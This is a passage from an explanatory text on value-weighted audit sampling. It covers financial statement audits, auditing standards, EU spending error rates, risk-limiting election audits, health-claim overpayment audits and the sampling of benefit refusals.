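The auditor could instead weight these customers by the year's sales to them, because a customer who bought $700,000 of goods is more likely to have a large unrecorded debt than one who bought $700. This doesn't cap the error as strictly as shipping documents do, because the customer may also owe money from earlier years. An unrecorded sale would also have lowered the sales figures used as weights.

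### Understatements in the sample and netting

A sample drawn to test overstatement will sometimes contain understatements. Suppose the auditor of the $5,000,000 ledger finds the two overstatements from before, with taints of 0.40 and 0.10, and two understatements, with taints of −0.25 and −0.15. Swinamer describes two ways of adjusting the Stringer bound for understatements.

Meikle's adjustment subtracts a lower confidence limit on total understatement. This limit is small because two understatements in 100 selections are weak evidence of how many the ledger contains. With the corresponding lower factors of 0.051 and 0.355, it is $50,000 × [0.051 × 0.25 + 0.304 × 0.15], or about $2,900. Leslie, Teitlebaum and Anderson subtract the full projected understatement, which is 0.40 × $50,000, or $20,000.

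| Treatment of the two understatements | Amount subtracted | Upper misstatement limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ignore them | $0 | $192,500 |
| Meikle | $2,900 | $189,600 |
| Leslie, Teitlebaum and Anderson | $20,000 | $172,500 |

Ignoring the understatements is the most cautious choice, since they can only reduce the net overstatement. Meikle's version combines two limits that may each be wrong 5% of the time, so it guarantees only 90% confidence even if both perform as stated. The third version subtracts an estimate that is often too high, but Grimlund and Schroeder found it reliable, probably because the Stringer bound is usually higher than it needs to be. Of the 12 large accounting firms they surveyed, five made no adjustment, three used Meikle's version, three used the third version and one used a different kind of limit that handles understatements directly.

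These adjustments are reasonable for taints of −0.25, but not for the $100 balance. If the auditor selected that balance, the third version would subtract $30 million from the limit and Meikle's would subtract $1.5 million. Either amount would hide any plausible overstatement elsewhere in the ledger.

The auditor also has to decide when netting is legitimate. The AUASB gives a case in which it clearly is, because the auditor has traced both halves of a single mistake. If a clerk credits one customer's payment to another, the first customer's balance is too high and the second's is too low by the same amount, so total receivables are correct. The AUASB accepts that the auditor may not need to count this as a misstatement when testing the total, although it may matter for the risk of fraud or for debts that customers might not pay.

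Netting two unrelated errors is harder to justify. Suppose a company has recorded $170,000 owed by customers it invented and failed to bill $40,000 of genuine sales. The net overstatement of $130,000 is below the tolerable misstatement of $150,000. But the unbilled sales do not correct the false entries, and the PCAOB expects the auditor to consider the nature and cause of misstatements as well as their amounts. Finding fraud also ordinarily requires the auditor to consider its wider implications. A cautious auditor would therefore report the understatements separately and not deduct them when computing the overstatement limit.

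### A manager who knows the selection rule

The studies of error direction do not separate mistakes from fraud, so they are a poor guide to how a manager would misstate the accounts on purpose. A manager who knows that the auditor uses MUS can consider which false entries the auditor is least likely to find.

This knowledge gives the manager little advantage in overstating the ledger. Suppose the manager wants to add $150,000 of false receivables to bring the ledger to $5,000,000. With 100 independent draws, the auditor has a 4.8% chance of missing all of them, whether there are three false customers or 3,000. Systematic selection is certain to pick three false balances of $50,000, so the manager does better with many small ones. But if those are scattered through the file, the chance that they all escape selection is still only about 5%. If the auditor instead examined every balance above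 $50,000 and nothing below it, the manager could avoid detection by keeping each false balance under the cut-off.

Auditors may be more likely to accept a false balance they examine if it is small. An auditor who cannot confirm a $50 debt may be tempted to dismiss it as trivial, even though a wholly false $50 balance projects to $50,000 of misstatement. The protection against splitting depends on auditors taking small balances as seriously as large ones.

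Hiding a debt is much easier. If the company owes a supplier $60,000 and the auditor samples the payables ledger at a $50,000 interval, an entry for the full amount is certain to be selected. If the manager records only $100, the chance falls to 0.2%, and if he leaves the debt out, it falls to zero. Each dollar he removes lowers the chance of detection, whereas each dollar added in an overstatement raises it. A business owner who wants to pay less tax can understate sales in the same way. Swinamer notes that a tax audit checks whether a person's income was larger than stated, so a sample weighted by declared income would favour the entries the owner was most willing to show.

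An auditor dealing with this manager needs a measure of size that the manager did not set. Bank payments made after year-end and statements obtained directly from suppliers both meet this need to some extent. For example, the auditor can give a $60,000 payment in January a weight of $60,000 when choosing what to check, whatever the ledger showed in December.

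## What auditing standards require and what audit firms do

The international auditing standards and the two American sets do not require auditors to use monetary unit sampling, or to sample at all. An auditor who decides to sample takes on several duties, most of which apply whether the auditor picks the items by computer or by eye.

### Duties that come with sampling

The international standard is ISA 530, and the AUASB's Australian edition has the same requirements. In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 2315* covers public companies, while most other audits follow the AICPA's AU-C 530.

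| Question | ISA 530 | AS 2315 | AU-C 530 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large a sample? | Large enough to make sampling risk acceptably low | Based on tolerable misstatement, allowable risk and expected errors | Large enough to make sampling risk acceptably low |
| What about the errors found? | Project them, except for a proven anomaly | Project them | Project them |
| What if the auditor cannot test a selected item? | Count it as a misstatement | Seek other evidence if counting it as a misstatement would change the conclusion | Count it as a misstatement |
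| May the auditor sample without statistics? | Yes | Yes, ordinarily with a comparable or larger sample | Yes, ordinarily with a comparable sample |

The American standards say "should" where ISA 530 says "shall", but an auditor who departs from a "should" has to justify it.

ISA 530's rule on items the auditor cannot test stops a company from escaping an error by losing the document. Suppose one of the 100 selected customers has no file. The auditor may pick a substitute only when the test does not apply to the item, as with a properly voided cheque, so a lost file does not qualify. The auditor can try another test, such as looking for later payments from the customer. If that fails too, the balance counts as a misstatement. Treating the whole balance as false would raise the upper limit for an otherwise clean sample from $149,800 to $237,200. The PCAOB also wants the auditor to consider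 whether the missing evidence casts doubt on management's integrity.

ISA 530 lets an auditor leave an error out of the projection as an anomaly if it is demonstrably not representative of the population. The AUASB expects this to be "extremely rare" and requires extra testing that gives a high degree of certainty. Without these limits, an auditor could call both errors in the earlier sample with taints of 0.40 and 0.10 anomalies and have the company correct them. This would cut the upper limit from $192,500 to $149,800, and the ledger would pass. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, contrast this with AU-C 530, which requires the auditor to project the results. However, the AICPA's sampling guide discusses cases in which an auditor may leave an error out.

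Monetary unit sampling appears in ISA 530 only as an option. In the appendices, the AUASB says that value weighting "may be efficient" because it directs work to the larger items and can reduce the sample size. The standard's main selection methods also include haphazard selection, in which the auditor follows no set technique but tries to avoid bias. The PCAOB accepts both haphazard and "random-based" selection, and the latter includes monetary unit sampling.

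The PCAOB's amendment of 15 December 2026 changes only paragraph .11 of *AS 2315*, on non-sampling risk, so the rules on selecting, projecting and evaluating samples stay the same.

### Samples without statistics

Under ISA 530, a sample is statistical if the auditor selects it at random and uses probability theory to evaluate it. Otherwise it is non-statistical, and the auditor judges the result without a calculated limit. The auditor may choose either approach, but wanting a smaller sample is not a valid reason for the choice. Factors such as tolerable misstatement and expected errors should affect sample size similarly under both approaches.

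Neither the AUASB nor the PCAOB sets a confidence level or requires an upper misstatement limit. The auditor has to compare the projected misstatement with the tolerable misstatement and allow in some way for sampling risk. An auditor relying on judgement could therefore accept a ledger whose upper limit, if calculated, would exceed the tolerable misstatement. For example, the sample with two errors gave a projected misstatement of $25,000, a sixth of the tolerable $150,000. In the PCAOB's example of a comfortable result, the projection is a fifth of the tolerable amount. An auditor who reasoned from that example could accept the ledger, although the upper limit was $192,500.

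The example does assume that the auditor drew a sample large enough for the errors expected. According to the AICPA's table, an auditor of this ledger who expects misstatement of a fifth of the tolerable amount needs 155 selections for 95% confidence, and this one drew 100. The AUASB suggests a more useful comparison, between the projection and the misstatement the auditor expected when setting the sample size. If the projection is larger, the auditor may conclude that the sampling risk is too high. An auditor who planned for no errors would then treat the first one as a warning, as they would when using the formula.

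Non-statistical sampling makes sense in some cases. GAO mentions records that are not in electronic form and stock counts at agencies that keep no continuous inventory records. Without a file of amounts, an auditor cannot easily number the dollars to draw a sample from them.

### The manual for US federal audits

The GAO manual, published jointly with the council of federal inspectors general, gives individual auditors much less discretion. It says auditors who need a sample "generally should" use statistical sampling, because it lets them determine objectively whether they have done enough work. The inputs on risk and materiality are still subjective.

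The manual recommends monetary unit sampling when the auditor knows the amount of each item, is mainly testing for overstatement, expects little misstatement in total, and can rule out an error larger than the item's recorded amount. The main alternative is classical variables sampling. The auditor usually samples items within strata and estimates the total from the sampled items' average error or from the ratio of their audited to recorded amounts.

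| What the auditor expects | Method |
|---|---|
| Errors in 10% of sampling units or fewer | Monetary unit sampling |
| Errors in 10% to 30% | Judgement, with a sampling specialist |
| Errors in more than 30%, or understatements larger than the recorded amounts | Classical variables sampling |
| Item amounts unknown | Random or systematic sample of items, at least 25% larger |

The percentages are GAO's policy, and other auditors may use different ones. A wrong guess about the error rate makes the sample less efficient but does not invalidate it. The last row applies, for example, to a shipping log without prices. If monetary unit sampling would have needed 100 selections, the auditor would start with at least 125. GAO calls the 25% increase a rough estimate, because auditors can't calculate the correct sample size without the amounts.

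An auditor may use one sample for several purposes, such as checking that payments were correct and that somebody approved them. In that case, GAO asks for at least 45 different transactions and tells auditors to evaluate the approvals with the software's monetary unit module instead of the usual table for counting failures. Large payments are over-represented in a monetary unit sample, so the share of sampled payments that lack approval does not estimate the share among all payments.

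After testing, the auditor calculates a projection and an upper limit. The auditor asks the agency to correct the projected amount or lists it as uncorrected, and uses the upper limit to assess how much could still be wrong in the statements as a whole. On the manual's form, the auditor then records whether the balance is free of material misstatement as "yes", "no" or "not enough evidence". For the sample with the $192,500 limit, the answer would be "not enough evidence".

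If a value-weighted sample contains many errors, GAO has the auditor keep the sample but evaluate it with the normal approximation, a method the manual calls classical PPS. The threshold is 10 errors in a sample of 75 to 100, errors in 10% of a sample of 100 to 300, or 30 errors in a larger sample. For the earlier sample with 30 taints of 0.10, the projection is $150,000 and 1.645 standard errors come to about $38,000, so the limit is about $188,000, compared with $338,000 under the Stringer bound. On a ledger with errors like these, normal limits are high enough in about 92% of samples, so the auditor gives up a little reliability for a much lower limit. The normal formula fails badly when errors are rare, and the thresholds keep auditors from using it in those cases.

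GAO says auditors generally should consult a sampling specialist before using classical variables sampling, before switching formulas, and when they find a significant number of understatements in a sample meant to test for overstatement. The advice also covers non-statistical sampling. An auditor needs "highly persuasive" evidence and the audit director's approval to leave an error out of the projection.

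### What six large firms reported

Christensen and colleagues asked sampling experts at the head offices of the Big Four and two other international accounting firms open-ended questions. For tests of balances and transactions, four of the six firms emphasised statistical methods, mainly monetary unit sampling, and the other two used non-statistical methods. The researchers contrast this split with around 1980, when almost all firms used statistical methods, and the early 1990s, when almost all used non-statistical ones.

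The firms' numbers also differed. The last column below applies each firm's lowest and highest confidence levels to the $5,000,000 of receivables, with a tolerable misstatement of $150,000 and no expected errors.

| Firm | Confidence level | Misstatement the firm plans for | Selections |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 1 | 30–95% | Client's expected error rate times an expansion factor | 12–100 |
| 2 | 63–95% | 20% of tolerable misstatement | 34–100 |
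| 3 | 50–96% | The smallest error that auditors record | 24–108 |
| 4 | 40–95% | Often none | 18–100 |
| 5 | 33–95% | 0.25–0.75% of the balance | 14–100 |
| 6 | 50–95% | Often none | 24–100 |

These results fit the sample sizes the firms reported, mostly between 10 and 100 items. Sample size also depends on how much misstatement a firm plans for. At 95% confidence, a firm that plans for none would take 100 selections from this ledger, while firm 2, which plans for some, would take 155.

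Firm 1 uses 30% confidence when inherent and control risks are low and its analytical procedures, such as comparing sales with the previous year's, are effective. The resulting sample of 12 is very weak evidence by itself. If $150,000 of the receivables were wholly false, the sample would still include none of the false amount 69% of the time. Under the PCAOB's risk model, an overall risk of 5% would then require a risk of about 7% that such a misstatement arises and gets past all the other checks. That may well be true of a stable company with good controls, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on the auditor's assessment of those controls. Firms 1, 4 and 5 also go below 50% confidence, where the Stringer bound is no longer conservative in large samples.

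All six firms allowed haphazard selection in at least some tests of balances, and three required a larger sample when auditors used it. The AICPA's guide suggests an increase of 10% to 50%. A larger sample reduces chance variation but does not reduce bias, such as a habit of passing over files that are hard to find. There seems to be little reason for haphazard selection when the list is electronic, since a spreadsheet can draw a random sample in seconds.

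The experts described errors in samples as the hardest part of the work. One said that audit teams sometimes fail to project an error because it looks small. Another said that most auditors cannot recalculate a projection by hand and "do not understand which errors cause the large projection of an error". The GAO manual gives an example that shows how this can happen. At an interval of $300,000, a $50,000 error in a $500,000 item adds only $50,000 to the projection, because the item is larger than the interval. A $100 error in a $1,000 item has a taint of 10%, which is applied to the whole interval and adds $30,000. Someone who judges errors by their dollar amount would dismiss the second error.

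Firms' policies on anomalies ranged from a complete ban to letting teams set errors aside without consulting anyone outside the team. Firms also judged sampling risk in different ways. One technique was to reject the balance if the projected misstatement exceeded half the tolerable misstatement, and to use judgement if it was lower. On the $5,000,000 ledger, that cut-off is $75,000. Planning for that much misstatement at 95% confidence takes 385 selections, so with a sample of 100, projections in most of the range below the cut-off should also lead to rejection.

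Inspections had influenced some of these policies. After the PCAOB pressed firms on how they tested revenue, one firm began requiring samples of at least 25 items on audits under the board's standards. If those items were selected in proportion to value and contained no errors, the 95% upper limit on misstatement would be 12% of recorded revenue. This minimum stops a team from skipping the test, but the auditor still needs much other evidence. Earlier PCAOB inspections, covering 2004 to 2007, had also found that teams struggled with errors in samples.

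Answers from six head-office experts can show that these policies exist and how far they differ. They are weaker evidence of what audit teams do, and they do not cover smaller firms. They are also more than a decade old and predate much of the software auditors now use.

### Testing every transaction

An auditor who tests every item has nothing to project and no sampling risk, but the PCAOB points out that non-sampling risk remains. In its June 2026 manual, the GAO considers complete testing most appropriate for populations with a few large items, and otherwise still relies on samples.

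Software that reads a whole ledger produces a list of exceptions for the auditor to examine. GAO does not count these items as a representative sample, so the auditor needs further evidence about the remaining items unless they are immaterial or other work already covers them.

Suppose a program compares the $5,000,000 of receivables with shipping records and matches $4,700,000 of it. The auditor examines the other $300,000 in full, and the company corrects any errors. The matched balances could still be false if somebody forged the shipping records. Testing them at the same $50,000 interval would take 94 selections, but the auditor can also count the match as evidence. If the auditor judges that the comparison would miss a material misstatement 30% of the time, the allowable risk for the sample rises from 5% to about 17%, and 57 selections are enough. This reduces the sample by about two-fifths,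 provided that the 30% estimate is right.

Complete testing can replace a sample when the program has access to all the information needed to determine whether an item is correct. Recalculating the interest on every loan from signed contracts nearly meets this condition, but confirming receivables with customers does not.

### The error rate in EU spending

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's budget, publishes probably the best-known estimate of this kind. Each year it selects payments by monetary unit sampling and estimates the share of spending that broke the rules. Because this method weights selection by value, the estimate is the sample's average taint.

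The estimated error rate for 2025 was 3.8% of an audited €130.8 billion, or about €5 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *The devil in the details*. The court treats anything above 2% as material. It considered the errors widespread and gave an adverse opinion on spending for the seventh year in a row, although it approved the accounts. The rate was highest, at 6.6%, in cohesion funding, which supports jobs and regional development.

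The Brussels Times' *Auditors flag 3.8% spending errors as EU budget delivers science, recovery reforms* gives the earlier rates as 4.2% in 2022, 5.6% in 2023 and 3.6% in 2024. The reported rise to 3.8% in 2025 is weak evidence of a real increase. If the court drew each euro independently and every irregular payment was wholly ineligible, which is the worst case for precision, it would need about 300 selections to show with 95% confidence that a rate of 3.8% exceeds 2%. It would need about 840 in each year for the fall from 5.6% to 3.6% to exceed its margin of error, and about 68,000 in each year for the rise from 3.6% to 3.8% to do so. Even if irregular payments were only 30% ineligible, that last figure would be about 19,000. A sample large enough to support the adverse opinion can therefore reveal very little about small changes from year to year.

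The rate also combines different kinds of error. Eunews' *MFF 2028–2034* (2026) attributes 51% of it to ineligible projects or costs, 26% to breaches of procurement rules and 19% to missing documents. Ineligible spending alone would then come to about 1.9%, just below the threshold. Missing documents add 0.7 percentage points, and some of those payments may have been proper. A city that broke tendering rules may still have built a useful bridge at a fair price. The European Commission rightly replies that an error does not automatically mean fraud or waste, but the court is testing whether spending followed the rules, so it counts a payment that nobody can document as an error.

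The Commission also makes its own estimates by other methods, and the court regards those as minimum figures. The two bodies have disagreed about this for years.

The court gave a separate, qualified opinion on €45.4 billion from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. Countries receive this money for reaching agreed milestones and targets, regardless of their actual costs. An auditor can check whether a country met a target, but has no invoice to show that a payment was, say, 30% too high. To calculate a taint, someone would first have to decide how much a half-met target is worth. The Commission has proposed a similar model for much of the EU's budget from 2028.

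## Value-weighted checks in elections and public programmes

Election officials, like auditors, want to know whether a reported total is wrong by enough to matter. In an election that means enough to change the winner, so the winning margin takes the place of tolerable misstatement. To check the total, officials choose batches of paper ballots, such as all those from one polling place, and compare a hand count of each batch with the reported figures.

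*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) describes four risk-limiting audits from 2008. An audit is risk-limiting if it has a fixed minimum chance of leading to a full hand count whenever that count would show a different winner. The risk limit is the largest chance that officials stop early and certify the wrong candidate, so it corresponds to the risk of incorrect acceptance in a financial audit. A company can correct its accounts from a projection, but officials must count every ballot before changing a result, because sampling error in a projection could unseat the real winner. A false alarm therefore creates extra work but doesn't change a correct result.

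Most state laws at the time instead required audits of a fixed share of precincts, such as 1% in California. Dopp (2009), in *Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling*, calculated that in a contest with 500 precincts, a 3% audit would almost certainly detect an outcome-changing miscount if the margin was wide, but would have less than a 10% chance of doing so in some close contests. Officials also need a rule for deciding whether the errors they find leave the winner in doubt, because people and scanners disagree about a few marks in almost any large pile of paper ballots.

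### Why the weight is possible error

In a ledger, an item's recorded amount is both the measure of its size and the most by which it can be overstated. Recorded votes do not set such a limit. Take a batch of 300 ballots in a two-candidate contest. If the machine reported all 300 for the winner and all were really for the loser, the winner's margin is overstated by 600 votes. If it reported all 300 as blank, the overstatement is at most 300. If it reported all 300 for the loser, any error can only have understated the margin.

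Suppose a batch has b ballots, and the machine reported w votes for the winner and l for the loser. The largest possible overstatement is then b + w − l, and officials draw batches with probability proportional to this number. These four batches come from the 2008 race for county supervisor in Santa Cruz, where John Leopold led Betty Danner by 2,139 votes.

| Batch | Ballots | Leopold | Danner | Largest possible overstatement | Share of the margin |
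|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1007, polling place | 692 | 367 | 205 | 854 | 40% |
| 1019, by mail | 378 | 186 | 128 | 436 | 20% |
| 1028, by mail | 365 | 136 | 174 | 327 | 15% |
| 1073, by mail | 20 | 11 | 3 | 28 | 1.3% |

The second and third batches are nearly the same size, but the second is a third more likely to be selected because Leopold won it. Dopp criticises methods that use the number of votes cast as the weight, because that number is an inaccurate measure of the possible error.

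Weighting by possible error instead of recorded votes matters most when votes are missing. In Humboldt County, California, a voting system's database dropped an entire batch of 197 ballots. A sample weighted by recorded votes could not select that batch, just as a monetary unit sample can't select an account with a zero balance. Weighting by possible error gives the batch a weight of 197, provided that officials have their own record of how many ballots it holds.

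The taint of a batch is the overstatement found divided by the largest overstatement possible in that batch. A hand count of the 20-ballot batch in the table showed that the machine had overstated Leopold's lead by one vote out of a possible 28, a taint of 3.6%. In a batch of 448 ballots, an overstatement of four votes gave a taint of 0.7%. In contests with several losing candidates, officials express the overstatement of each margin as a share of that margin and use the largest share, since one wrong vote matters more when the lead is narrow.

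With this weight, the logic of monetary unit sampling applies almost unchanged. Across all the Santa Cruz batches, the possible overstatement adds up to 26,655 ballots plus the margin of 2,139, or 28,794 votes. If Danner had really won or tied, at least 2,139 of those votes, or 7.4%, would be actual overstatement. No taint can exceed 1, so each draw would have at least a 7.4% chance of selecting an overstated batch. By van Heerden's formula, with possible votes of error in place of guilders, the probability that all 18 draws miss is then at most 0.926^18, or about 25%.

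### The California audits

All four audits had a risk limit of 25%. Two weighted each batch's chance of selection by its possible error and evaluated the sample with the trinomial bound, a simpler version of the multinomial bound used in financial auditing. The other two gave every batch within a group the same chance of selection.

| Contest in 2008 | Selection | Margin | Batches counted | Ballots counted | Errors found |
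|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Marin, Measure A | Equal chances | 5.1% | 12 of 18 | 4,336 | None above 4 votes in a batch |
| Yolo, Measure W | Equal chances | 51.4% | 6 of 114 | 2,585 | One vote too many, one too few |
| Marin, Measure B | Possible error | 19.1% | 14 of 544 | 3,347 | None |
| Santa Cruz, supervisor | Possible error | 9.6% | 16 of 152 | 7,105 | Two small overstatements |

All four ended without a full count and confirmed the reported result.

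To use the trinomial bound, officials sort the sampled batches into three groups: those with no overstatement, those with a taint below a threshold chosen beforehand, and those at or above it. They then work out how likely a sample this good would be if the errors were large enough to change the winner. If the probability is 25% or less for every pattern of errors that large, they can stop.

The middle group keeps small errors from forcing a large audit. In Santa Cruz, the threshold was 4.7%. Officials made 19 draws, which selected three batches twice. Seventeen draws showed no overstatement and the other two showed taints of 0.7% and 3.6%, so the audit ended. If officials had counted those two batches as wholly wrong, they would have needed 52 draws to meet the same limit.

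Weighting saved a good deal of counting. Hall and colleagues estimate that a simple random sample in Santa Cruz would have needed 38 batches and about 13,000 ballots, almost double the actual number. Some batches there could have contained an error of 49% of the margin, so errors in two or three of them could have changed the outcome, and an equal-chance sample would easily miss those batches. For Measure B, the method used in Yolo would have taken about 4,900 ballots instead of an expected 3,400. The two weighted audits cost $1,723 and $3,248, or about 50 cents a ballot, excluding the hours the statisticians spent turning the election software's output into usable data.

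The Measure B audit also shows that a loose size measure increases the number of draws needed. Marin's software could not report vote totals for each deck of postal ballots, so the team assumed that every ballot in a deck had been reported for the winner and really belonged to the loser. That assumption is safe, but it inflates the possible error. With exact totals for every batch, ten clean draws would have met the 25% limit, instead of the 14 the team made.

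A 25% risk is high by auditing standards. The team chose it to reduce the work in these pilot projects, and thinks the actual risk was almost surely much lower, since 25% applies to the worst case. Lowering the risk limit to 5% in Santa Cruz would have raised the minimum number of clean draws from 18 to 39.

Some states tried to reduce the work of auditing by assuming that no batch could be very wrong. A New Jersey law let auditors assume that machines had miscounted at most 20% of the votes in a district. Under that assumption, seven clean draws would seem to be enough in Santa Cruz, but if it were false, they could leave a risk of 58%, even with the correct weights. Hall and colleagues reject the assumption because nothing supports it and the Humboldt batch was 100% wrong. Dopp accepts such a cap, arguing that a competent cheat would avoid results that voters could see were impossible.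 But she would let candidates add suspicious-looking batches to the audit, which seems a necessary safeguard if officials rely on suspicion to catch the largest errors.

Because these calculations were hard to run during a count, Hall and colleagues also sketch an audit that needs none. Officials would count each contest in full with a probability of

P = f/20 + 1/(1000m),

where f is the share of the electorate entitled to vote in the contest and m is the margin as a fraction. A statewide contest with a 1% margin would have a 15% chance of a full count, and a local one with 0.5% of the voters and a 5% margin would have a 2% chance. This weights the checking by how many people a contest affects and how easily it could be wrong, without any measure of error in the batches. But a wrong result in the local contest would then survive 98% of the time. They call the proposal a straw man and its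 constants arbitrary.

### When the size measure is wrong

A size measure that is too low is much more dangerous than one that is too high. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, examine audits that sample individual ballots. Officials use a list of batch sizes, called the ballot manifest, to choose a batch with probability proportional to its listed size, then pick a ballot from that batch.

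Suppose an election has only two batches of ballots. One holds 49 ballots, all for candidate W, and the other holds 51, all for candidate L, so L has won by two votes. Someone who controls the declared batch sizes can make W appear to have won under each of three kinds of audit.

| What officials sample | False declaration | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots alone | W's batch has 51 ballots, L's has 49 | W leads by 2% |
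| Machine records, each checked against its ballot | L's batch has 47 ballots, so four have no record | Every record is right, and W leads 49 to 47 |
| Ballots, each checked against its machine record | W's batch has 53 ballots, so four records have no ballot | Every ballot matches, and W leads 53 to 51 |

A larger sample doesn't help, because in the first row it only makes officials more certain that W leads by 2%. No declared size in the table is wrong by more than about 8%, but that is enough when the margin is 2%. Real batches are rarely so one-sided, although in Connecticut's 2024 presidential vote the margin in 26% of batches differed from the statewide margin by 30%.

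The last two rows correspond to the auditor's problems of completeness and existence, so the total number of ballots has to come from a source outside the voting machines.

Audits of whole batches remain valid despite some mistakes in the batch sizes, as long as no batch contains more error than its stated maximum. In the Santa Cruz audit, the hand count included provisional ballots that were missing from the reported totals, which changed the margins in some batches by as much as eight votes. The team treated every change as an error and could still stop the audit, partly because most of the extra ballots were for Leopold. A batch listed with 20 ballots that really held 400 would be a more serious problem, because it would rarely be selected and its taint could be far above 1.

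Officials can prevent all this by counting the ballots in every batch by hand, without reading the votes. In a model by Fuller and colleagues, the count would take nearly 14,000 hours for California's 16.1 million ballots, far longer than the audit itself. They propose a faster two-step check.

1. Officials estimate the size of every batch to within about 5%, for example by weighing it. If each of the machines' figures also agrees with the estimate to within about 5%, no declared size can be wrong by more than 10%.
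2. They draw batches in proportion to declared size and count the ballots exactly. Van Heerden's formula again gives the chance of missing every batch whose size is too inaccurate.

The second step is a value-weighted audit of the size measure. On its own, this audit would rarely find a batch whose declared size was far too small, but the weighing has already ruled out such batches.

At a margin of 3%, officials in California would count about 21,000 ballots to check batch sizes, instead of 16.1 million. But they would have to compare 836 ballots with their machine records, instead of 263, to allow for the remaining inaccuracy. The whole audit would take 32 hours, about 1/438 of the time needed with a full manifest. These hours are based on assumptions about how fast people handle paper, not on a trial. One batch outside the tolerance stops the audit, and a batch of 100 ballots has to match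 exactly.

Comparing single ballots takes far less counting than comparing batches. Georgia's batch audit of the 2024 presidential contest, which had a margin of 2.2%, covered 753,651 ballots. At 25 seconds a ballot, that is more than 5,200 hours of work. But officials can compare single ballots only if the machines keep a record of each one that people can match to the paper ballot.

### Overpaid health claims

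Health insurers and public health programmes do have amounts of money to weight by. *Sample Design for Audit Populations* (Norris, 2018) describes audits of Medi-Cal, California's version of the Medicaid programme for people with low incomes. A clinic may have submitted a million claims over three years. The auditor draws a sample, checks the clinic's records for each sampled claim and decides how much of it the programme should not have paid. The auditor then extrapolates the disallowed amount to all the claims, and the clinic has to repay that sum or one based on it.

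In a financial audit, a projected error leads to more investigation, but in an audit of health insurance claims it leads to a bill. Overestimating the error harms the clinic directly, so the useful figure is a lower limit on the overpayment. Cohen and Naus (2007), in *A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims*, design a sample for this purpose. They group claims by dollar amount, examine all the extremely large ones separately, and sample relatively more from the higher-value groups. The clinic is billed for the estimated overpayment minus an allowance for sampling error.

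Within each group, auditors choose a sample size that will probably bring the sample's average claim close to the group's average. If claims in a group have a standard deviation of $40 and the auditor wants to be within $10 of the group's average with 95% probability, the sample needs (1.96 × 40/10)², or 62 claims. A group of larger claims with a standard deviation of $400 would need about 6,100 for the same precision. If the auditor instead wants to be within 10% of each group's average, and the averages are $100 and $1,000, then 62 claims from each group are enough.

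Cohen and Naus want this closeness because the dispute may end in court. The insurer would prefer a sample with many large claims, and the provider would prefer one with small claims. A sample whose average claim matches the group's is harder for either side to attack. But everyone knew the claim amounts before the audit, and matching their average doesn't ensure that the sample contains the right share of overpaid claims, which determines the bill.

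The lower limit uses the normal approximation, which tends to set both upper and lower limits too low when errors are rare. Suppose 1% of a provider's equally large claims are wholly wrong and the auditor samples 100. The 95% lower limit exceeds the true overpayment in only about 0.3% of samples. In 92% of samples it is zero or below, so the provider pays nothing. This protects providers, but the insurer needs a larger sample to recover much.

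### Claims that are partly wrong

Statisticians who plan these samples often assume that each claim is either entirely payable or entirely disallowed. This makes the mathematics easier because the auditor can use the known claim amounts and a guess at the error rate to predict how much the errors will vary. A pilot sample would give better information, but the clinic would then have to pull its records twice.

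For planning, it is usually safe to assume that each claim is either wholly right or wholly wrong. Norris proves that if every partial error is the same proportion of its claim, the required sample is never larger than the most cautious sample calculated under that assumption. Suppose a clinic has submitted 10,000 claims of $100 each, and $100,000 is not payable. If 10% of the claims are wholly wrong, a random sample of 400 typically gives a 95% lower limit on the overpayment of about $75,000. If 20% are half wrong, the overpayment is the same, but the limit is typically about $84,000 because the errors vary less.

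The same assumption can be badly unfair, however, when the auditor calculates the repayment. Norris gives an invented example of six claims totalling $453.30, of which two are fully payable, two are fully disallowed and two are partly disallowed. The actual errors come to $171.90, or 38% of the money. Disallowing the whole of every claim that contains an error would raise that to $275.80, or 61%. Extrapolated to $1 million of claims, the clinic would owe about $229,000 more. Using taints avoids this by counting only the disallowed fraction of each claim.

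Norris also assumes in the basic model that large and small claims are equally likely to be wrong. Cohen and Naus justify grouping by amount partly on the grounds that larger claims are more likely to be overpaid, though they call this an "intuitive impression". An auditor can find out whether a particular provider's larger claims are wrong more often by comparing error rates between groups after the audit. Either design gives usable estimates if the selection within groups is random.

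### Refused claims

Cohen and Naus deliberately don't sample claims with a value of zero. That makes sense for an insurer that wants its money back, because it can't have overpaid a claim on which it paid nothing. But the audit therefore can't find patients whose claims the insurer wrongly refused.

Sampling only payments can make a programme look much better than it is. Suppose 1,000 people are each entitled to $200. The programme pays 900 of them correctly and wrongly refuses the other 100. A sample of payments, weighted or not, will show an error rate of zero, although the programme has withheld $20,000, a tenth of what it owed. Some public programmes therefore draw a separate sample from the list of refusals.

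Unemployment insurance programmes in the United States have checked refusals as well as payments nationally since the early 2000s. Under the Department of Labor's Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme, each state draws random samples every week and reinvestigates the cases. Most states examine 480 payments a year and 150 refusals of each of three kinds: those based on the applicant's past earnings, on the reason for leaving the last job, and on other conditions such as being available for work. The department reports payment errors as a share of the money paid and refusal errors as a share of cases. If 10% of one kind of refusal are wrong, a state's estimate from 150 cases has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way, so it can reveal a serious problem but not a small change.

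The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food, separates "active" cases, which are households that receive benefits, from "negative" cases. In the 2024 fiscal year, states' overpayments to active cases came to 9.26% of the money paid out, and underpayments to 1.67%. The US Department of Agriculture adds the two to get a payment error rate of 10.93%, rather than subtracting one from the other to get 7.59%, so one family's overpayment can't cancel another's shortfall. The rate covers only active cases, so it leaves out families that the state wrongly turned away.

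That family's case is a negative case, meaning one in which the state refused an application or suspended or ended benefits. Reviewers check whether the decision was right and whether the state followed the required procedure, including the notice it sent to the household. The resulting error rate is a percentage of cases, and a correct refusal can count as an error if the notice was defective. The rate therefore can't be converted into money withheld or added to the payment error rate.

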